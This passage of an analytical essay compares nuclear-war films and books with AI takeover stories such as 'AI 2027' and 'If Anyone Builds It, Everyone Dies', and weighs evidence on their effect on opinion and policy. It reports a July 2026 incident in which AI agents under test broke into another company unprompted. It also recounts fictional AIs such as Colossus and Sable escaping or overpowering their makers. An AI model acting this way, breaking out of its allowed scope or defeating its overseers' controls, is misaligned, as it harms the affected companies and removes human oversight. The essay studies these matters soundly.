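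Anatoly Gromyko is the closest known link between *Letters from a Dead Man* and the Soviet leadership. He helped get the film made, which suggests that well-connected people who already doubted the official line on nuclear war used the film to spread their view.

The conservatives' prediction that a film like *The Day After* would weaken only the United States also does not fit well with what the two governments did. The United States deployed its missiles in Europe on schedule, within weeks of the broadcast that was supposed to stop them. Four years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty under which it destroyed more missiles than the United States did. Neither outcome shows that the film was harmless, because other pressures on both governments were much stronger. But Gorbachev described the concession behind that treaty as a response to world opinion, which included the Western voters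 whom the conservatives considered the weak point.

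## What AI takeover stories have been shown to do so far

The most detailed AI takeover stories have had less time than the nuclear ones to influence governments. Films about hostile machines are decades old, and WTOP quotes James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, as complaining, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." But the two best-known stories offered as serious warnings came out in 2025.

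*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, appeared online in April. It describes month by month how a fictional American company builds AI systems that take over its research while China tries to catch up. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a few people end up with enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions have read the story. They also describe a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

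*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and call for an international halt. Part of the book tells the story of an AI named Sable that escapes its makers and destroys humanity.

### Vance and Biden

Vice President JD Vance is the most prominent official to say that he read *AI 2027*. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, Interesting Times, on 15 May 2025. Six days later he released *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance told Douthat that he worried about the subject and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

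Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A story has had some success if a vice president treats a pause as a real question. But the fear of China behind Vance's doubt is also the reason nobody stops in the deadlier ending of *AI 2027*.

Policy did not move towards a pause. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of policy that favours faster development over reducing risk. Vance assured the radio host Glenn Beck that the administration was securing American dominance over China in AI (The Blaze, *'Full pedal to the metal'*). He sounded more uneasy in Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), but he was talking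 about some uses of AI and people treating it as a person, which have little to do with a takeover.

There is less evidence of the book's effects. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it, but publishers ask for such endorsements, and his does not mention any decision the book influenced.

The best-known claim that an AI story changed policy concerns *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which President Joe Biden watched at Camp David in 2023. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, had watched the film with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

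News outlets soon made stronger claims. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, and headlines elsewhere suggested that Biden had started taking AI seriously because of the film. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Drezner traced the headlines back to the Associated Press report and found that the later articles added no new information about the order.

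That report described months of work. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and he had questioned executives and campaigners. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Drezner suspects that the fakes had more effect on Biden and the film had more effect on Reed. Popverse points out that Reed did not make clear in his interview when the screening took place, so most of the work may have been under way before it.

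The table applies the attribution test to both men and to the case of *WarGames* and Reagan's 1984 computer security directive.

| Question | Vance and *AI 2027* | Biden and *Mission: Impossible* | Reagan and *WarGames* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he see the work? | Yes, by his own account | Yes, according to an aide who watched it with him | Yes, and the White House diary lists the screening |
| Does a record of the time link it to a decision? | No | Loosely, in the aide's interview | No, but participants later described the link |
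| Does the decision match the work? | No, policy favoured speed | Partly, since the order covers safety but also privacy, jobs and competition | Yes, on break-ins over phone lines |
| Would it have come anyway? | There is no decision to explain | Almost certainly | Probably, within a few years |

The one advantage of Biden's case is that Reed spoke within days of the signing, while Kaplan collected his account of Reagan's question decades later. *WarGames* is still the stronger case, because Reagan asked a question specific enough for an official to answer, while Reed described only a feeling.

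### What people believe after a warning

Researchers have tested warnings about AI on the public more carefully than they tested most nuclear stories, but mostly with headlines and articles rather than whole stories. The largest experiments are in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three studies of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, recruited in the first half of 2024. Each participant read five headlines with short summaries, all on either AI's existential risk, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.

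The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. That is roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the others did not move. Participants still rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation.

Longer reading may have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little sign that it does. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles, one of which compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence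 in safety testing.

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing, so both changes almost certainly happened, although Bayes factors do not measure how large they were. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central idea of a takeover story.

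The only survey here that directly concerns either 2025 work was done at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

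The jump in the median overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved from the one around 50% to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the book and the survey. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and people who have just heard an argument may feel some pressure to agree with it.

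Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The host, Greg Kestin, had put counterarguments to Soares, and the experts may have found these more persuasive than the newcomers did, but the two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to tell.

The evidence for an effect on support for regulation is weaker. In a pilot study by Wilson, 56% of participants said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52% said they were more concerned about catastrophe. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many gave these answers to be agreeable.

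A better-designed test concerns other disasters. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story with an AI system about how a disaster would affect their own lives. Others either read an expert's story on the same subject or wrote with the AI about something unrelated. The disaster was a cyberattack on satellites in one experiment (894 people) and a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in the other (1,007 people).

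Both personal stories made the danger feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations, but they affected policy views very differently. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, which put the average writer above about 70% of those who had read the expert's story. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and the gain over unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from chance.

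The satellite result suggests that a story can change policy views on a subject most people have never considered. In the science experiment, too, the effect on attitudes came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject. If the same is true of AI takeover, stories will have the most effect before people have made up their minds, which is consistent with the result for newcomers at Harvard.

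Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and concluded that extinction is a poor theme for mobilising the public. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets off people's defences against thoughts of death, and that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth.

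Those explanations come from general psychology. Coming last also does not mean having no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants did become more concerned. Trippenbach's team also treats *The Day After* as having changed opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, though surveys at the time found that views on weapons barely changed.

Viewers' sense of efficacy fell after *The Day After*, but the effect of AI takeover stories on efficacy seems to be almost unstudied. The nearest result is that readers in Hou and colleagues' study lost confidence in safety testing. Testing is one of the main remedies that companies and governments offer, so readers who stop believing in it might demand something stronger or might give up. Hou and colleagues did not ask which of these responses their readers had.

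### Present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing to people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction adds to hype and investment, and these distract from present harms. The paper responds that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment then led to more worry about extinction.

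Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim that extinction stories distract readers from AI's present harms. In their first study, people who saw extinction headlines rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The second study gave the claim some support, because readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within what chance would produce.

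The distraction claim looks wrong for individual readers, or at least the effect is too small and irregular to worry about. It is more plausible for institutions, which have limited time. A reader can rate extinction 6 and biased software 8 without one rating lowering the other, but a committee that spends four of its ten days of hearings on extinction has six left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

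### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, the science editor Geoff Brumfiel described 1,200 agents all working together on the attack and called it "sci-fi coming to life". The research group METR reported in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack, so NPR's account made the event sound a little more like a film than it was.

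Calls for restraint followed quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training, announced on 18 August. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to coordinate the speed of development.

*AI 2027* had been out for fifteen months before the intrusion and *If Anyone Builds It* for ten, while OpenAI's pause came about five weeks after the intrusion. On timing alone, the intrusion explains the pause far better than the stories do. Similarly, in the autumn of 1983, worry about nuclear war rose more after the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner than after *The Day After*. But the stories could have had a less visible effect, by giving people a ready explanation of what they were seeing.

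Focus groups suggest an influence in the other direction, with the Hugging Face intrusion affecting how people receive the warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports July and August sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they heard each message. The message that worked with all four groups began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the intrusion, and then turned to catastrophe. That order uses a real event to prepare people for the larger warning, but focus groups cannot show how much the event added.

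A survey can't neatly separate the effects of a story and a real AI incident if the incident makes the story more credible and the story makes the incident more frightening. Suppose an incident occurred between June and September, and support for pausing AI development rose from 60% to 75% among people who had read *AI 2027* and from 45% to 60% among everyone else. The incident would explain the 15-point rise in both groups, and the gap between them might exist only because worried people are more likely to read the story. If support among readers had instead risen by 25 points, the story might have prepared them to react more strongly to the incident, but the larger rise could also be because its readers follow AI news more closely.

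The Harvard survey, Hou's experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's studies all ended before July 2026, so the intrusion cannot have affected their results, and they cannot show how people respond to a takeover story now.

Even before 2026, real cases seemed to draw more public attention than warnings did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after prominent scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

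### Thirty years of cyber doom

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They expected one within six to twelve months and were hurrying to brief Congress. Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity policy had followed the same script for thirty years. In that script, people declare a catastrophe inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and say that only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. Reporters then treat the worry of serious people as evidence that the danger is real.

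The phrase itself has a history. Lawson describes how RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method in the 1990s, after the success of the ABC film. Its 1996 exercise on cyberspace imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks. The United States is now at war with Iran, he writes, and cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning is useful, but thinks such scenarios also serve as marketing aimed at Congress, and that they often backfire. (He repeats the claim that Reagan's diary credits the film with helping to change his views, which the diary does not support.)

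Lawson's strongest point is that a scenario is not evidence that the events in it will happen, however many experts help write it. The past record is also relevant evidence. If the yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe in the United States had been 10% since the mid-1990s, the chance of going thirty years without one would have been about 4%. Anyone who now expects a catastrophe within a year has to explain what has changed.

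The best reply is that in July 2026 AI agents broke into an outside company without anyone telling them to, and investigators documented it. The old exercises covered hypothetical attacks by humans. The break-in happened, even if a firm has an interest in being heard by Congress. The companies have also given a date, which the warnings Lawson describes mostly lacked, so by October 2027 it will be clear whether they were right about the timing.

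The reply supports a smaller claim than the companies made. The intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can break into a company's systems in ways their makers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that they are about to shut down banks or water supplies. Lawson is right to ask for more than a rehearsal before believing that.

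## Which features of nuclear stories carry over to AI takeover stories

The technology ethicist Tristan Harris appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary about AI and its risks. According to Netflix Junkie's *‘The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After's Haunting Nuclear*, he has presented the documentary as a modern counterpart to *The Day After* and stressed that 100 million Americans watched the 1983 film at the same time.

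Even an AI film that fully matched the effects of *The Day After* would do less than Harris may hope, because *The Day After* affected people's worries and intentions much more than their opinions on weapons. Whether an AI film could match those effects depends on which features of the nuclear stories produced them and whether AI takeover stories share those features.

### Colossus

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, is both a nuclear story and an AI takeover story. In the film, the American government gives sole control of its nuclear missiles to a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains. Inverse explains that the machine is meant to remove human emotion and error from nuclear brinkmanship. The review *Colossus (1970)* (2022) treats the film as Hollywood's answer to *Dr. Strangelove*, because a computer can't go mad like General Ripper.

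Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines link. When the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The engineers later try to replace the warheads' triggers with fakes, but Colossus has been watching and detonates two missiles as a lesson. It offers people peace under its rule or "the peace of unburied dead".

In the film *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, the victims still die in nuclear explosions and two governments still own the weapons. The main difference from earlier nuclear stories is that a computer decides whether to fire them. SF Encyclopedia's "Colossus, the Forbin Project" describes the computer as developing ambitions of its own, but Colossus claims to be doing what its makers asked, which was to prevent war. They had not thought to tell it what else they wanted to preserve. This resembles the present worry about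 AI systems that pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend.

The film has no documented effect. It earned only about $300,000 in the cinemas that the trade press tracked, while *WarGames* earned about $125 million thirteen years later. An online essay, also called *Colossus*, describes the film's warning as so implausible that it is "disarmingly ineffectual", since few people in 1970 thought computers were about to rule the world. The poor earnings are weak evidence for that view, because the studio released the film without publicity and it had no major stars. In October 2026 a blogger at Thanks for that, Jim suggested in *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970* that *Colossus* might be the most prophetic film ever made. A premise that seemed silly to one audience can worry a later one, though one blogger proves little.

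### Features that mostly carry over

In *Fail-Safe*, a broken part and two suspicious governments cause a disaster nobody wants. AI takeover stories often have similar plots. In *AI 2027*, the AI race continues because the United States and China don't trust each other to stop. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth uses Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can make an accident more likely.

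The dangers in the two kinds of story could also combine in real life. A 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that AI systems in rival nuclear command networks could push each other to extremes. It compared this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped trillions of dollars off share prices in under an hour.

Somebody could have replaced the capacitor in *Fail-Safe*, whereas in a takeover story every part may be working while the system pursues the wrong goal. This difference makes a remedy harder to describe, but it matters less to viewers, who in both cases watch a series of understandable decisions lead to something nobody chose.

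Experts have also warned the public about both nuclear weapons and AI in dramatic form. The 1946 book *One World or None*, with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Walter Lippmann and others, became a best-seller and then a short film, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. *AI 2027* has a former OpenAI researcher as its lead author, and *The AI Doc* features Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

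However, AI experts contradict each other about the danger itself. In Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, the reviewer describes feeling whiplash as the documentary moved between people who expect a sort of utopia and people who expect the end of humanity. In 1946 the experts argued about what to do with the bomb, but they agreed that it could destroy a city. A viewer of *The AI Doc* could reasonably conclude that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, and so see little reason to write to a senator.

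Hersey and the makers of *The Day After* showed the bomb through people like their readers and viewers. The best-known AI takeover stories seldom do this. In *AI 2027*, for example, the main characters are a company, two governments and the AI systems. In experiments, personal disaster stories made a danger feel closer than an expert's story did, which suggests that AI takeover stories about ordinary people could do the same.

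Nobody knows how a superintelligence would kill people, so writers of AI takeover stories have no equivalent of burns and radiation sickness. Even in *Terminator 2*, a film about machines exterminating humanity, the scene that NPR host Scott Detrow says always disturbed him is the nuclear blast over Los Angeles, which the heroine watches from a playground. Nevil Shute found one way around the problem in *On the Beach*, which is mostly about people waiting to die.

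Officials have long rebutted nuclear stories, sometimes clumsily. In 1982 the Canadian filmmaker Terre Nash filmed a speech by the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott and released it as *If You Love This Planet*. According to Drollette's *Introduction* (2026), Reagan's Justice Department labelled the film foreign propaganda, and the resulting press coverage made it famous. When it won an Oscar, Nash thanked the department for its "tremendous effort" in promoting the film.

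AI takeover stories will also draw rebuttals, but from a less united side. In 1983 the government that responded to *The Day After* also controlled the weapons. Today some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of companies that build AI, while President Trump, whom Kluth quotes, says that "whoever wins AI wins". A company can also adopt a takeover story's message, much as George Shultz did with *The Day After*, by agreeing that the danger is real and presenting its own work as the safeguard.

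The dispute over extinction carries over almost unchanged. Schell and Martin argued about whether a nuclear war would leave survivors, and people now argue about whether a superintelligence would. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, compares AI's dangers with nuclear winter rather than with the sudden effects of an attack, and warns against the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Climate scientists revised their estimates of nuclear winter several times as their models improved, but people who disagree about AI extinction have no agreed quantity to model, so their dispute may last longer.

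### Features that carry over only in part

#### Hiroshima

Hersey's readers already knew that one bomb had destroyed a city, so nobody could dismiss the danger as imaginary. AI has had no such event. *Foreign Affairs*, Minval Politika's Russian translation of a 2026 essay from the American journal, says that AI has not yet had a decisive moment of the kind that turns fear into political action.

AI takeover stories existed before the attack they were used to describe. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, "Skynet Day" became shorthand for the attack, a reference to the machine network in *The Terminator*. Nuclear novelists, by contrast, had taken their images of injury from real survivors.

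Still, most of what nuclear stories show goes beyond what happened at Hiroshima. Nobody has seen two countries destroy each other with thousands of warheads, so writers had to imagine it, but they could extrapolate from what one bomb had done to one city. Writers of AI takeover stories have no comparable starting point.

#### Shared science

American and Soviet officials agreed on what a warhead would do to a city, so people could argue about policy. Stimson accepted Hersey's facts, and Shultz disputed nothing in *The Day After*. A viewer of an AI takeover story can reject its premise. Geoff Brumfiel, the NPR science editor, says nobody knows how AI works, which makes the outcome very hard to predict.

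Scientists agreed about the blast, heat and local fallout of nuclear weapons, but not about the worldwide effects that Shute, Schell and Sagan relied on. So AI takeover stories resemble nuclear stories about extinction, whose science was also in dispute, more than those about a single city.

#### Someone who gives the order

In most nuclear stories a person could have acted differently. The Nation writes that in real history, too, somebody always had to give the order, and "on a few important occasions, someone refused". According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an American president alone can order a launch, but Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order. Kluth thinks the Cold War metaphors don't fit AI in this respect, because they are all about people using a technology, and AI models may become players themselves.

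The reply is that humans decide earlier, when they build the system, release it and connect it to other things. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* traces the idea of a machine that starts a nuclear war from 1960s television to *Mission: Impossible*, and its title sums up the objection. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether people slow down. A story can therefore still have someone who gives the order, but the order may be a product launch, which looks much less dramatic than turning a missile key.

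#### A remedy in one sentence

Randall Forsberg's freeze fitted in a sentence. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is just as short. The trouble is that it has rivals. The essay in Minval Politika lists three borrowed from the nuclear age:

- Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with adequate regulation could have powerful chips.
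- Altman and others want an expert body with powers to inspect, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Others would revive arms control and mutual vulnerability to steady the race between the United States and China.

None of these proposals is hard to explain, but a film can hardly build support for all of them. The nuclear freeze also had rivals, including Reagan's missile shield, and it failed in the Senate despite being easy to state. Still, its simplicity helped volunteers collect signatures and put the question on ballots, so AI campaigners would benefit from agreeing on one simple proposal.

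#### Two governments and countable weapons

A plot with two governments is easy to follow, and it allows scenes like the telephone calls between leaders in *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*. *AI 2027* also has two main sides, one American company and China, but in reality several companies are competing within each country.

Warheads are also much easier to count than AI models. According to Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, people can copy, transfer and adapt the models. If two governments with 5,000 warheads each agree to scrap 1,000 each, and one secretly keeps ten of them, it has a quarter of one per cent more than the 4,000 it was allowed. But if several companies agree to delete a dangerous model and one keeps a copy, that company can still make as many copies as its computers will run.

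This argument is weakest on computers. Belfield wants to control chips because advanced models need large numbers of them and they are physical objects. The nuclear record was also more mixed than people remember. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all got the bomb despite the rules, and the essay attributes much of the restraint elsewhere to American pressure or to cost.

#### Everyday benefits

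Brumfiel says the only job of nuclear weapons is to incinerate us, whereas he can ask AI about his dog. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months. People who campaigned against the MX missile gave up nothing in daily life, but people who watch an AI takeover story may use AI at work the next morning and may hope, as Kluth does, that it will cure diseases.

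The contrast is weaker than it looks. Supporters of deterrence credited nuclear weapons with the enormous benefit of peace, and many voters agreed. People can also oppose a future superintelligence without giving up their current chatbot, just as opponents of nuclear weapons could keep using electricity from reactors. AI companies will probably argue that chatbots and superintelligence cannot be separated, and some users will believe them.

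#### Warnings from the builders

Hersey was a reporter, Shute a novelist and Nicholas Meyer a film director, but many of the people warning about AI takeover have worked for AI companies, and some run them. Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who wrote the letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed in 1939.

The builders of the atomic bomb also warned about it. Scientists who had built the first bombs founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945 (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026), and Oppenheimer contributed to *One World or None*. Unlike these scientists, Amodei and Altman are still selling the technology they warn about. Lawson uses the term "unofficial" fiction for scenarios that companies produce to influence policy from outside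 government.

Audiences therefore have a reason to distrust a takeover story from an AI company that they did not have to distrust Hersey. That reason applies less to employees who resign, since quitting costs them money. Their warnings are more like those of the atomic scientists, although they could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

### Rewriting *The Day After*

We can get a rough idea of which documented effects of *The Day After* depended on its being about nuclear war by imagining that ABC had made it about AI, with the same families in Kansas and Missouri, and changing one thing at a time.

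| Change | Effect most at risk | Why it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches the missiles | The rise in support for the president | None known |
| AI shuts off power and water, and no bombs fall | Lower estimates of one's own survival | The hospital scenes could stay much the same |
| Scientists dispute whether it could happen | Both changes in belief and the will to act | The dispute would bring publicity |
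| Many companies own the technology | Intention to write or join | Campaigners could pick one company or one bill |
| Viewers use the technology every day | Intention to write or join | The film could be about future systems only |
| People watch at different times | Greater attention to the subject | A real incident could start the same conversation |

The first change, roughly the one *Colossus* made, would alter only a few minutes of the film, which never makes clear who fired first. Viewers would see the same burns and the same hospital, so their distress and their pessimism about surviving would probably remain. Shultz could tell viewers that American policy existed to prevent what they had just seen because deterrence is meant to stop governments, but he could not have said this about a machine that has no fear of retaliation.

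Removing the bombs would weaken the story's effect more. Viewers had been reading about radiation for decades and could work out what a warhead would do to their own town, but few can picture an AI takeover. The story might still distress them. The older study showed that even a film about woodworking accidents could upset people, and a scene of patients dying in a hospital without electricity would probably be enough.

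The scientific dispute over AI takeover would matter most in the discussion after a film. When ABC broadcast *The Day After* in 1983, it followed the film with a discussion among people who all accepted that a nuclear attack on Kansas would be at least as bad as the film showed. A panel following an AI takeover film would probably debate whether the events shown were possible at all, which could leave unsure viewers thinking they had seen science fiction.

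*The Day After* did not propose a remedy, so an AI film without one would be no different in that respect. Nuclear freeze groups offered a remedy at viewing parties. An AI film could get the same help only if organisations agreed on something for viewers to do and had it ready.

The largest loss might come from the last change, which has nothing to do with AI. Much of the effect in 1983 came from the publicity and the conversations, and it reached people who had not watched. ABC had added to the sense of occasion with an eight-page guide to coping with *The Day After*, which Just Security describes. Drezner (2026), in *The brutal, powerful legacy of Threads*, judges that *Threads* had less influence on opinion and policy at the time than *The Day After*, although he considers it the most devastating film about nuclear war. This suggests that a film's content does not fully explain its influence,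 but the comparison is loose because the two films reached different countries under different governments.

Researchers could run part of this test properly by filming several versions and showing each to a random group. They could then compare the effects of a human launch and a machine launch, or of bombs and blackouts. But they could not reproduce two weeks of national argument in a laboratory.

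### Does the nuclear precedent help?

Most recent published comparisons are about governing AI, not about stories. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electrification, citing shared systemic risks and early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing each technology at home is more urgent and should come before attempts at international frameworks.

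The strongest case against the analogy, made in War on the Rocks, is that the American military guards its warheads to keep them out of the wrong hands, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as they can. The military's system for restricting access to warheads therefore gives little guidance about AI models.

This is a good argument about treaties and inspections, but it applies much less to stories, since a takeover film could frighten people whether or not anyone can count AI models. People who think AI is too unlike the bomb for the precedent to help are therefore probably right about policy, which depends on the remedy, the number of companies and the difficulty of verification. They are less likely to be right about attention, mood and the intention to act, which depend more on the victims on screen and the film's publicity.

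The other view is that the incidents of 2026 have narrowed the gap, and in one respect they have. *WarGames* influenced policy partly because it raised a narrow question that one office could answer. "Will AI take over?" is too broad for that, but "Can AI agents get out of a test environment and break into another company?" is narrow enough, and since July the answer has been yes. War on the Rocks uses the case to argue that keeping AI under control looks much harder than keeping warheads secure. A screenwriter could now base a plot on a documented event, and a president who asked whether it could really happen would get a quick answer.

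The incidents have done little to show people what the harm would look like. According to the essay in Minval Politika, they are unlikely by themselves to create lasting political pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have caused no large-scale damage. That seems right, and it suggests that a closer nuclear parallel than Hiroshima is the 1966 crash in Spain of a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons. The crash showed that precautions could fail, but it did not show anyone what a nuclear war would look like.

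The parallel is imperfect because the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were pursuing a goal, which a crashing bomber is not. The intrusion was also reported the month it happened, unlike the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so the audience for the next AI takeover film will already have heard of a real escape.
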